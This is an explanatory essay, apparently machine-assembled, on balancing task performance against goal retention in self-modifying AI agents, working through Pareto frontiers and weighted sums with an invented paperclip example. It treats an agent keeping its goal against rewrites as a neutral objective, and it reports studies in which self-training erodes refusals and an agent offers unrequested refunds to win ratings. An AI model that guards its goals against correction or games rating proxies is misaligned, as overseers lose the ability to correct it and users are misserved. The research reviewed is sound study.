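# Balancing task performance against keeping one's goals: Pareto trade-offs and the objection to weighted sums

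## Why doing the task and keeping the goal can conflict

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Textbook problems usually treat the agent's goal as fixed and concern how well the agent can achieve it. That approach is poorly suited to agents that change. People come to care about new things, developers retrain AI models, and a program with access to its own source code could in principle rewrite the part that sets its goals. When such a change is possible, it matters both how much better the agent would do its task afterwards and whether it would still have that task as its goal. A change can be good in one of these respects and bad in the other.

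Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics for choices that are scored on several measures at once. Whether it is the right tool for trading off task performance against keeping a goal depends partly on the philosophical question of whether keeping a goal matters in itself or only as a way of achieving it.

### Terms

A *goal* is what an agent is trying to bring about, as represented in whatever steers its choices. Theoretical work usually represents it as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. In a neural network, the goal may be a tendency spread across billions of parameters, which makes it hard to identify. An *objective* is a quantity that someone wants to maximize, and a multi-objective problem has two or more of them. AI papers often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters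 here because an agent with a single goal can be scored on two objectives.

One of those objectives is *task performance*, which is how much the agent achieves of its goal while it still has that goal. The other is *goal retention*, which can mean either how likely the agent or its successor is to still have the original goal later, or how closely its later goal matches the original. These measures differ because an agent with an even chance of keeping its whole goal is not in the same position as one that is certain to keep half of it. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, also considers the pace of change. He distinguishes "goal stability", where the top-level goals do not change significantly, from "moderated goal evolution", where they may change but not too suddenly.

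Goal retention concerns only final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new. A paper clip maker that switches wire suppliers still has the same final goal.

*Self-modification* is an agent's change to its own program, parameters or goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models it by treating each action as a pair. At step $t$ the agent chooses a move in the world, $\check{a}_t$, and what will guide its choice at step $t+1$. In one version of the model, that guide is a policy, a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. In the other, it is a utility function, so that $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$. An agent that leaves its goal alone always picks $u_{t+1} = u_t$. Under this model, a Mars rover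 that drives into a rock and damages its computer has also changed its policy.

Other writers define self-modification more broadly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) includes indirect routes, such as manipulating a human controller or influencing the development of a future AI. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) includes changes to how an agent learns and to the test it uses to accept further changes. On that view, an edit can make the agent harder to correct later without affecting its current performance.

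*Goal drift* is gradual or unintended change in the goal an agent acts on, and it does not require self-modification. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift in language-model agents by putting a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio with instructions to minimise carbon emissions. In some runs, the instructions also told it to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards the emissions goal. An agent that continues to pursue profit after completing that step has drifted, although its parameters have not changed. Other changes of goal are deliberate. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, but who may not like children at the time.

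### Achieving a goal, having it, and someone else achieving it

An agent can keep a goal for years without making progress on it, so having a goal is different from achieving it. An easier mistake is to count a high score on the agent's current utility function as success, even if that function has changed. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to play chess through a text interface, with a reward for legal moves and for wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. From then on, it gets a perfect score at every step and has no reason to play chess. It succeeds by the new function, but it has lost the original goal and fails to achieve it. The definition of task performance therefore refers to the original goal.

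Someone else can also achieve an agent's goal. Suppose a factory replaces its paper clip machine with a better one, and more clips get made, but none of them by the old machine. Whether this furthers the old machine's goal depends on whether the goal was to make clips itself or for more clips to exist. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers an AI that builds a more capable second AI and gives it a copy of its own formula for success. If the formula counts only clips made by the AI using it, the two AIs compete for the same steel, but if it counts all clips, whoever makes them, the second AI is an ally because its clips also further the first AI's goal.

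Salib expects self-regarding goals to be the default because developers will mostly reward systems for what they do themselves. A training signal that rewarded a system whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little. This seems right about training signals, but it is less clear that the goal a system learns must be restricted in the same way, since on Salib's own account systems often learn something other than what was rewarded.

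### Rewrites that raise ability

Better reasoning helps with almost any goal, so many agents would probably find it useful. Programs that rewrite themselves to reason better already exist in a limited form. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, a language model with two software tools, and ran 80 rounds of self-revision. In each round, an archived agent reviewed logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

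A new version entered the archive if it compiled and could still edit code. These criteria test ability, so a version with a different goal could meet them. There was little opportunity for that in this system, because the language model was frozen, the task came from an external prompt, and the agents had no access to the process that chose among them. But Zhang and colleagues envisage later versions that rewrite their own training scripts, including those for the underlying model, which could also change whatever goals the model had learned. Their experiment is good evidence that rewriting can raise performance, but the threat to the goal is an extrapolation from it.

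The essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will reduce his reluctance to commit murder by 1%. He could save lives by giving the money to charity, and a man with 99% of Gandhi's pacifism is unlikely to hurt anyone. His pacifism therefore gives him a reason to take a pill that weakens it. He would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer outright, however much money he was offered, so the conflict arises when the loss of pacifism is small and the gain is real.

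### More capable successors

An agent that does not modify itself can still build a successor. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines the successor alignment problem as the one AIs must solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned to them. Salib argues that this is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for humans, and that copying the formula for success does not solve it.

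In his example, developers train an AI with a formula that rewards it for making paper clips. During training it makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal clips for its own sake. It then trains a second, more capable AI with the same formula. The second AI discovers that casting clips in a mould is far more efficient, collects large rewards for doing so, and comes to value casting. It makes more clips, so it is an improvement by the formula, but it is a disaster for the first AI's actual goal because steel that could have been bent now goes into moulds. The first AI cannot prevent this by copying its goal into the second, since that goal is somewhere in its parameters and it may be no better than its developers at finding it.

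Both AIs show goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training. Salib cites a real case of an agent that was rewarded for opening chests in a training world where chests always outnumbered keys. When moved to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The experiment shows a single agent with a goal its designers did not intend, but the agent was not asked to build a successor. The idea that maker and successor each misgeneralise in their own way therefore rests on argument rather than experiment.

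Some agents may not face this conflict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent maintains them over time, and sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. If an agent's goal tiles, the agent can become more capable without losing it.

### Further training

When an AI retrains on new data, no separate predecessor remains. Salib treats such an AI as becoming its own successor, and he thinks the same reasons for caution apply whether or not it is still the same individual.

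This case has more experimental evidence than the others. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after self-training, in which a model generates its own practice tasks and learns from its attempts at them. Safety scores fell for every model. They also tested two models for safety every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training and found a clear downward trend. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Storing memories also reduced safety, even with no change to the underlying model. After a coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of software problems, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

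These agents were not assigned the task of refusing harmful requests. They had learned to refuse in earlier training, so the erosion of that behaviour is at best analogous to losing a goal. *SEABench* (2026) raises the separate objection that comparing scores before and after self-training does not establish that self-training caused the failures, rather than chance or something else. The steady decline over 200 steps makes chance a less plausible explanation, but it does not trace any particular failure to a particular update.

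In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, a customer service agent remembers that refunds came with good ratings and starts offering refunds that nobody has asked for. Its ratings may well go up, but it is now acting to get good ratings, which used to be only a sign that it had helped the customer.

### Resources spent on safeguards

Performance and retention can also compete when the goal does not change, because protecting a goal takes time, computing power or materials that the agent could have used for the task. A clear example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design described in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to a given utility function. Searching for proofs uses computation, and the machine cannot make improvements that it cannot prove useful. Zhang and colleagues considered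 such proofs impossible in practice, so they relied on test scores instead. To limit the resources spent on testing, they tried each new agent on ten tasks first and kept longer evaluations for stronger candidates.

Bostrom mentions that an agent might spend spare resources on backup systems and perimeter defences. He also describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips, and which keeps checking that there really are 32 after it has made them. This last case is slightly different, because the checks guard against having failed at the goal and would not stop the agent from losing it. What Bostrom calls storage costs illustrate the trade-off better. If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or processing and will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete that part. None of these examples includes measurements, so they show that safeguards compete with the task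 but not how much they take away from it.

### An invented example

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure improvement and drift together. They had a small language model revise its own answers to 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each, and plotted answer quality against a "Goal Drift Index". Early cycles improved the answers with little drift, while later improvements came with more, as one would expect from a trade-off. But the index tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistics of the answers, and a model that kept its goal perfectly would also change its answers as it improved them. The paper also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled before the 20-cycle limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Its numbers would be a poor basis for a worked example.

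The numbers in the table below are made up. An agent whose goal is to make paper clips can leave itself unchanged or rewrite itself in one of three ways.

| Option | Change | Task performance (output per day) | Goal retention (chance that the goal survives, in tenths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No change | 1 | 10 |
| B | Limited rewrite | 5 | 5 |
| C | Full rewrite | 10 | 1 |
| D | Clumsy rewrite | 4 | 4 |

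Under A, the agent makes one unit of clips a day and is certain to keep its goal. Under C, it would make ten units a day for as long as it had the goal, but the goal has only a 10% chance of surviving the rewrite. The agent either keeps the whole goal or loses all of it, so the 5 for B means a 50% chance of keeping it. Neither column shows what happens if the goal is lost. The agent might then make no clips, or it might keep making them for some other reason.

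B produces more clips than D and is more likely to keep the goal, so anyone who cares only about these two things can rule out D. From A to B to C, output rises but the chance of keeping the goal falls. The table doesn't show how many clips a 0.1 difference in that chance is worth, so we can't rank these three options from the table alone.

The table's last column, which scores goal retention, may also not belong there. Bostrom, and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro before him, argued that an agent has reason to keep its goal because doing so makes it more likely to achieve that goal. If that is the only reason, retention matters only for the clips it leads to, and scoring it alongside output risks counting the same clips twice. Two columns may be right if there is another reason to care whether the goal survives.

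## Pareto-optimal compromises and the ones a weighted sum misses

In the paper clip example, the limited rewrite B is better than the clumsy rewrite D no matter how much a clip is worth. Multi-objective optimisation begins with such comparisons, which are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

Write $P(x)$ for the task performance of an option $x$ and $R(x)$ for its goal retention. Option $x$ *Pareto-dominates* option $y$ if

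$$P(x) \ge P(y) \quad\text{and}\quad R(x) \ge R(y),$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. B dominates D because 5 is more than 4 in both columns. No other option in the table dominates D, since A produces less and C is less likely to keep the goal. Without B, D would be a reasonable compromise.

An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available option dominates it. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of their score pairs, (1, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 1), with performance first.

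Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, justify discarding dominated options with an assumption about how someone might eventually choose. They assume the choice maximises a single number computed from the scores, and that this number goes up whenever one score rises and the other does not fall. Any such formula gives D a lower number than B. They consider this assumption very weak, and for most objectives it is. Goal retention could be an exception if someone wanted the agent's goal to stay open to correction, because more retention would then not always be better.

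### Weak and proper Pareto optimality

Two variants of the definition matter for the theorems about weights. An option is *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no available option is strictly better on both objectives. Suppose the agent could also choose option E, spending all its time guarding its goal and making no clips, for a score of (0, 10). No option scores above 10 on retention, so E is weakly Pareto-optimal. But A dominates E, because it keeps the goal just as surely and also makes a unit of clips a day.

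*Proper* Pareto optimality, which the operations researcher Arthur Geoffrion introduced, is stricter than the ordinary kind. With two objectives, a Pareto-optimal option is proper if, for some number $M$, no switch to another option gains more than $M$ times as much on one objective as it loses on the other. Every Pareto-optimal option in a finite list is proper, because one can set $M$ to the largest ratio of gain to loss among the possible switches.

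The test can fail when there is a continuous range of options. Suppose the agent could rewrite itself to any degree, and that a rewrite giving an output of $p$ units a day, for $p$ between 0 and 10, left it with a retention score of

$$r = 10 - \frac{p^2}{10}.$$

At $p = 0$ the agent produces nothing and is certain to keep its goal. A small rewrite adds $p$ units of output and lowers retention by $p^2/10$, so the gain is $10/p$ times the loss. This ratio is 100 at $p = 0.1$ and 1,000 at $p = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The starting point is Pareto-optimal because every rewrite lowers retention, but it is not properly Pareto-optimal because the ratio has no upper limit. Few people who cared about output at all would want to stay there.

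### Ideal and nadir points, trade-off rates and knees

The *ideal point* combines the best available score on each objective. In the table it is (10, 10), which no option achieves. The *nadir point* combines the worst scores among the Pareto-optimal options, here (1, 1). Adding E would not lower the nadir, because A dominates E. Together the two points give the range of scores within which the objectives trade off. B is four ninths of the way from the nadir to the ideal on both objectives.

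A *trade-off rate* is how much of one objective a move gives up for each unit gained on the other. Going from A to B loses 5 tenths of retention and gains 4 units of output, a rate of 1.25 tenths per unit. Going from B to C loses 4 tenths and gains 5 units, a rate of 0.8 tenths per unit. The agent therefore gives up less retention per unit of output as it moves along this frontier. On a smooth frontier, the local trade-off rate is the steepness of the curve. For the adjustable rewrite, this is $p/5$ tenths per unit, so each further unit of output requires giving up more retention than the last.

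A *knee* is, informally, a point on the frontier where a small improvement in one objective requires a large sacrifice in another. It appeals to people who don't want to state their preferences, because moving away from it in any direction seems to lose more than it gains. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, note that no quantitative definition is widely accepted. They propose measuring the most favourable trade-off available by moving away from each Pareto-optimal option, and defining the knee as the option where this measure is smallest.

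On the adjustable rewrite's curve, their definition puts the knee at $p = 5$ and $r = 7.5$, where one unit of output trades for one tenth of retention. In the table, the definition gives a less intuitive answer. The best exchange from A is to move to C, which gains 9 and loses 9, a ratio of 1, and the best exchange from C is the reverse. Moving from B to either A or C gains 5 and loses 4, a ratio of 1.25. A and C, with the lower ratio, therefore tie as knees, and B, the only moderate option, comes last. B illustrates why Giovannelli and colleagues warn against assuming that a knee lies in the middle of the frontier.

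Knees also depend on units. If the retention score were in percentage points instead of tenths, the same calculation would move the knee of the smooth curve from $p = 5$ to $p = 0.5$, even though the agent had not changed. Choosing a knee is therefore not entirely free of preferences.

### Positive weights give a Pareto-optimal option

The most familiar way to choose among Pareto-optimal options is to add up the scores with weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) credits the method to Lotfi Zadeh, in 1963. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on performance, and the rest on retention, the weighted sum of an option is

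$$S_w(x) = w\,P(x) + (1-w)\,R(x).$$

Making the weights add up to 1 loses nothing, because only their ratio affects which option has the largest sum.

If both weights are positive, the option with the largest sum is always Pareto-optimal. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose $x$ has the largest sum but some available $y$ dominates it.
2. Then one term of $S_w(y)$ is larger than the matching term of $S_w(x)$ and the other is at least as large, so $S_w(y) > S_w(x)$, which contradicts the assumption.

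The lecture slides *Decision Methods and Models* give the same argument and explain why the weights must be positive. If $w = 0$, performance drops out of the sum, so A and E tie at 10, and someone who breaks the tie carelessly could choose E.

The proof holds for any number of options, however their scores are arranged. If an option maximises a sum with positive weights, no other option is better all round. The objection to weighted sums is that some Pareto-optimal options never maximise the sum, whatever the weights.

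### Supporting lines

A picture helps to explain when this happens. Plot each option as a point, with performance along the horizontal axis and retention up the vertical one. All points with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on the straight line

$$w\,p + (1-w)\,r = c,$$

whose slope is $-w/(1-w)$. Increasing $c$ slides the line up and to the right without tilting it. To maximise the sum, slide the line outwards until it is about to leave the attainable set, the set of all score pairs that the agent can get. The last point or points that it touches have the largest sum. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it may touch the set somewhere else.

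At this last position the line is a *supporting line*, meaning it touches the set and the whole set lies on one side of it. If no supporting line passes through a point, no choice of weights can give that point the largest weighted sum. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) describes this limitation in the same terms, with hyperplanes replacing lines when there are more than two objectives.

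A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. When the attainable set is convex, each Pareto-optimal point has a supporting line through it with non-negative weights. To see why, let $x$ be a Pareto-optimal point. The points strictly better than $x$ on both objectives form a quadrant above and to the right of $x$, with its corner at $x$. This quadrant cannot overlap the attainable set, or $x$ would not be Pareto-optimal. Since both sets are convex and do not overlap, a straight line separates them. The line must pass through $x$, because $x$ belongs to the attainable set and is the corner of the quadrant. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. It therefore slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical, which means that neither weight is negative.

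When the line is horizontal or vertical, one of the weights is zero. According to Giovannelli and colleagues, when the problem is convex, the weakly Pareto-optimal options are exactly those that maximise a sum with non-negative weights, and the properly Pareto-optimal options are exactly those that maximise a sum with strictly positive weights. The adjustable rewrite fits this result. Its frontier is flat at $p = 0$, so the supporting line there is horizontal and the weight on performance is zero. Any positive weight on performance moves the maximum to some $p$ above zero.

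The adjustable rewrite's scores form a curve, which is not a convex set, but the region below the curve is convex. Filling in that region adds only dominated points, which cannot raise the largest weighted sum. Whether weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier therefore depends on whether it bulges outwards. If it has a dent, a straight line cannot touch the bottom of the dent without cutting through the set on either side. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) illustrates this with a frontier that has a whole stretch between two points that no weights can reach.

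### No weight selects the limited rewrite

B is in a dent of this kind. The weighted sums of the three Pareto-optimal options are

$$S_w(A) = w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 9w,$$
$$S_w(B) = 5w + 5(1-w) = 5,$$
$$S_w(C) = 10w + (1-w) = 1 + 9w.$$

| Weight on performance | A, no change | B, limited rewrite | C, full rewrite | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 0.25 | 7.75 | 5 | 3.25 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | A and C tie |
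| 0.75 | 3.25 | 5 | 7.75 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | C |

The weighted sums for A and C always add up to 11, so the larger is at least 5.5, while B's is always 5. B beats A only when the weight is above 5/9 and beats C only when it is below 4/9, so no weight makes B beat both.

A weighted sum never selects B because it applies a single exchange rate between output and retention. Moving from A to B gives up 1.25 tenths of retention per unit of output, while moving from B to C gives up only 0.8 tenths. Anyone whose weights justify the first move would therefore make the second as well. With a lower exchange rate, they might stay at A, or they might choose C because the two moves together lose an average of 1 tenth per unit.

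As a result, the agent leaves itself alone at a weight of 0.49 and rewrites itself fully at 0.51. A designer who adjusted the weight in search of a compromise would find only these two outcomes and might conclude that none existed. Changing the units doesn't help either, because dividing one column by ten has the same effect on the choice as changing its weight.

An *unsupported point* is a Pareto-optimal point, like B's, that no choice of weights makes the maximum of a weighted sum. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, describes each point by the set of weights for which it is optimal, and for an unsupported point that set is empty. In the table, A has all the weights from 0 to 0.5, C has all those from 0.5 to 1, and there are none left for B. If B had better scores, it would take some of the weights from A and C:

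| B's score on each objective | Weights on performance for which B's sum is largest | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Supported, at a corner |
| 5.5 | 0.5 only, in a tie with A and C | Supported, on a straight edge |
| 5 | None | Unsupported |

*Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) uses the same classification, calling the points in the top two rows "supported extreme" and "supported nonextreme". Bachtler points out that the literature has several conflicting definitions of "supported", but *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that the definitions coincide for combinatorial problems with two objectives.

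We can infer little from B's position about how good it is. If B scored 5.49 on each objective, no weights would select it, although it would be almost identical to a point that ties for first place. Someone may also have a good reason to want an unsupported option. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a smaller total amount of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. If the mixed site has too little of each, no pair of prices per kilo makes it the most valuable, so the owner's preference cannot come from a weighted sum.

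In combinatorial problems, where the options are combinations of separate parts, the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025). It is unknown whether rewrites of real agents would produce frontiers with dents. The table's frontier has a dent because its numbers were chosen to produce one, while the adjustable rewrite, whose numbers are also invented, has a frontier without dents.

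### Evenly spaced weights and unevenly spaced points

Engineers often use weighted sums to map the whole frontier rather than to make one choice. They solve the problem repeatedly with different weights, plot the results and let someone choose a point from the plot. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines two ways this goes wrong.

The first is the failure on dented frontiers, which Das and Dennis described as already well known. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) had treated it as known a year earlier. Das and Dennis contributed a geometrical argument for why it happens. They wrote about minimising objectives, so in their terms the method reaches all parts of the frontier only when the curve is convex. For scores to be maximised, as here, this means a frontier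 that bulges outwards.

The other problem arises even on frontiers without dents. People who used evenly spaced weights had often noticed that the points bunched together in some places and left gaps in others. Das and Dennis traced this to the frontier's slope. Each choice of weights gives the point where the frontier has a particular slope, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points only if the slope changes at the right rate along the curve. It usually doesn't, so an even spread of points may require very uneven weights.

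The adjustable rewrite shows how large the effect can be. Setting the slope of the frontier equal to the slope of the weighted-sum line gives

$$\frac{p}{5} = \frac{w}{1-w}, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{5w}{1-w},$$

until $p$ reaches its limit of 10 at $w = 2/3$. Increasing the weight on performance in steps of 0.1 then gives these outputs:

| Weight on performance | Output chosen | Retention |
|---|---|---|
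| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 9.97 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 9.84 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 9.54 |
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 8.89 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.38 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 10 | 0 |

Four of the eleven weights give the same extreme point, where the agent is certain to lose its goal. Four others give outputs between 0 and 2.14, where retention hardly changes. Only two fall in the range where the agent gives up a substantial part of its retention but not all. Outputs of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 require weights of about 0, 0.29, 0.44, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67.

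The effect is not always this strong. Giovannelli and colleagues use an example with two costs, $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, in which the best $x$ equals the weight on the second cost. With weights in steps of 0.1, neighbouring points on that frontier are about 0.19 apart at the ends and 0.14 apart in the middle, which is good enough for most purposes. But someone who doesn't know the shape of the frontier cannot tell in advance how strong the effect will be. This matters if they read a weight of 0.5 as a request for a balanced outcome, because a weight only sets the exchange rate between the two costs, and the outcome at that rate depends on the shape of the frontier.

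Uneven spacing is the easier of the two problems to fix. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) describes an adaptive method that starts with evenly spaced weights, looks for large gaps between the points found, and tries more weights in between. This would fill in the middle of the frontier for the adjustable rewrite. For the table, the method would find the large gap between A and C and try more weights around 0.5, but it would keep returning A or C until a stopping rule ended the search.

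In a lecture at MIT, de Weck and Willcox recommend normal-boundary intersection, a later method by Das and Dennis, because it spreads points very evenly along the frontier. They warn that on some dented frontiers it also returns points that are not Pareto-optimal and need filtering out. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), a study of ceramic components, acknowledges both drawbacks of weighted sums but considers the method usually good enough for a rough approximation of the frontier.

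### Tossing a coin between no change and a full rewrite

Defenders of weighted sums can reply to the case of B that the agent doesn't have to choose a single option outright. It could toss a fair coin, leaving itself unchanged on heads and rewriting itself fully on tails. Its average output score would be half of 1 plus half of 10, or 5.5. Its overall chance of keeping the goal would be half of 100% plus half of 10%, or 55%, which is a score of 5.5 in tenths. B scores 5 on both measures, so the coin toss dominates it on average scores.

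The coin doesn't have to be fair. If the agent chooses C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, its average scores are

$$(1 + 9q,\; 10 - 9q),$$

and these dominate B's for any $q$ from 4/9 to 5/9. On this view, it is no loss that the weighted sum never selects B, because a better option was available all along.

The argument works for any set of options. The average scores of a lottery between two options lie on the straight line between their points, at a position that depends on the probabilities. If the agent may use any lottery over its options, the averages it can reach fill these lines and everything between them. This region is the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the original points. In the example, it is a triangle with corners at A, C and D, and B lies inside it. Since the hull is convex, the result about supporting lines applies, so every Pareto-optimal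 lottery has the largest weighted sum for some weights.

Similar results hold for agents that make a series of decisions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies an agent that moves repeatedly between states and tries to keep several long-run average costs low. If the agent may randomise, the attainable averages form a convex shape with flat faces, and each Pareto-optimal corner is the best choice for some set of positive weights. The agent can reach any point on an edge between two such corners by randomising in at most one state. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds that randomising also turns the frontier between performance and fairness into its convex hull, which adds new trade-offs only if the original frontier curves inward somewhere. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves, for a two-dimensional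 example, that mixing at most two points can achieve any Pareto-optimal result.

Roijers and colleagues conclude from this that a planner needs the full Pareto frontier only if the agent must choose without randomising and the rule for the final choice may be something other than a weighted sum. Otherwise, the supported options are enough. A planner who accepts lotteries could therefore delete B from the table and keep only A and C.

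However, Roijers and colleagues point out that only lotteries between neighbouring corners of the hull are worth using. If B scored 7 on both objectives, a coin toss between A and C would still average 5.5 on each, which is worse than B. The useful lotteries would then be between A and B or between B and C.

The reply works better as an argument against B than as an argument for weighted sums. As Bachtler shows, the best weighted sum over a set of points is the same as the best over its convex hull, so allowing lotteries never raises the maximum. At a weight of 0.5, the coin toss ties with A and C at 5.5, and at any other weight either A or C has a larger sum than the coin. Someone who maximises a weighted sum therefore never has a reason to prefer the coin to both A and C. To choose the coin for the compromise it provides, they would need another rule, just as they would to choose B.

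The reply also assumes that average scores are what matters, which is open to dispute. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers and colleagues think that a coin toss may be an inappropriate way to decide a patient's treatment. The usual definition of the Pareto frontier for such decisions already uses averages, as *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses, so the coin's advantage over B is in its average scores. Each toss produces either an agent that makes one unit a day and is certain to keep its goal, or one that makes ten units a day and will probably lose it, but never one that scores 5.5 on both. B makes five units a day and has an even chance of keeping its goal. The two separate averages do not show that the coin's high output always comes with a poor chance of keeping the goal.

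## Whether one exchange rate can cover both aims

The exchange rate in a weighted sum works as a price. At a weight of $w$ on performance, one unit of output is worth

$$\frac{w}{1-w}$$

tenths of retention. This price is one tenth at a weight of 0.5 and three tenths at 0.75, and it is the same at every level. At a weight of 0.75, one more unit of output a day makes up for a fall from 100% to 70% in the chance of keeping the goal, and equally for a fall from 30% to zero.

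People rarely trade at a fixed exchange rate. Someone crossing a desert with ten litres of water might sell one litre cheaply but refuse to sell the last at any price. Anyone who uses a weighted sum for output and retention needs a reason to think that the rate between these two aims stays fixed.

### Enough output buys any loss of the goal

A chance cannot rise above 100%, but output has no natural upper limit. With any positive weight on output, however small, some amount of output therefore makes up for the certain loss of the goal. Suppose a rewrite gives an output of $p$ and a retention score of 0. Its weighted sum is $wp$, while the sum for option A, which leaves the agent unchanged, is $10 - 9w$. The rewrite wins when

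$$p > \frac{10}{w} - 9.$$

| Weight on performance | Output that makes up for certain loss of the goal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 991 |
| 0.001 | 9,991 |

Lowering the weight raises the number of units it takes for the agent to accept the rewrite, but some number is always enough. This is odd, because an agent that is certain to lose its goal in the rewrite never makes those 91 or 991 units for the sake of the goal, yet the weighted sum still counts them in full.

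A defender of weighted sums could reply that the problem is how we measured output. If the value of output levelled off, so that 1,000 units were hardly better than 100, a small enough weight on output would stop any amount of it from outweighing the goal. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes the answer depend on the scale used to value output.

### Equal weights on the logarithms select the limited rewrite

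Weighting two scores equally means nothing until someone specifies their units. If retention in the table is measured in tenths, equal weights make A and C tie at 5.5. If it is measured in percentage points, A scores 50.5, B 27.5 and C 10, so A wins.

Adjusting the weights can undo a change of units, but not a change to a curved scale. Suppose a designer takes logarithms of both scores before adding them. A logarithm rises whenever the score rises, so the options keep their order in each column and the same ones are Pareto-optimal. But the limited rewrite B, which no weights could select on the original scale, now comes first:

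| Option | Logarithm of performance | Logarithm of retention | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no change | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, limited rewrite | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C, full rewrite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D, clumsy rewrite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(The logarithms are to base 10.) B wins at any weight on performance between about 0.30 and 0.70.

The exchange rate is still constant, but it now applies to proportions. At equal weights, doubling the output makes up for halving the chance of keeping the goal. Moving from A to B is worthwhile at this rate because it multiplies output by five and only halves that chance, but moving from B to C is not, because it only doubles output and cuts the chance to a fifth. Adding logarithms with equal weights ranks the options in the same order as multiplying each option's two scores, which gives 25 for B, 16 for D and 10 for A and C.

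Logarithms also partly answer the objection that enough output can make up for any loss. The logarithm of a retention score falls without limit as the score approaches zero, so no amount of output makes up for the certain loss of the goal. But enough output can still make up for any loss that leaves some chance of keeping the goal. A rewrite that left a 0.1% chance would beat A if it produced more than 1,000 units a day.

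A weighted sum can select B once the scores are converted to logarithms, which gives defenders of weighted sums some support, but nothing so far gives a reason to prefer logarithms to the original scores. The right scale depends on whether going from 1 unit to 5 matters as much as going from 5 to 9 or from 5 to 25, and a weight contains no information about that.

### Setting weights before knowing the options

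A designer usually has to set the weights before seeing what the agent can do, especially if the agent invents its own rewrites. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Someone might choose an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing that seems sensible for the present population. If a new technology then allowed a much larger population, the total could grow so much that the average barely affected the choice.

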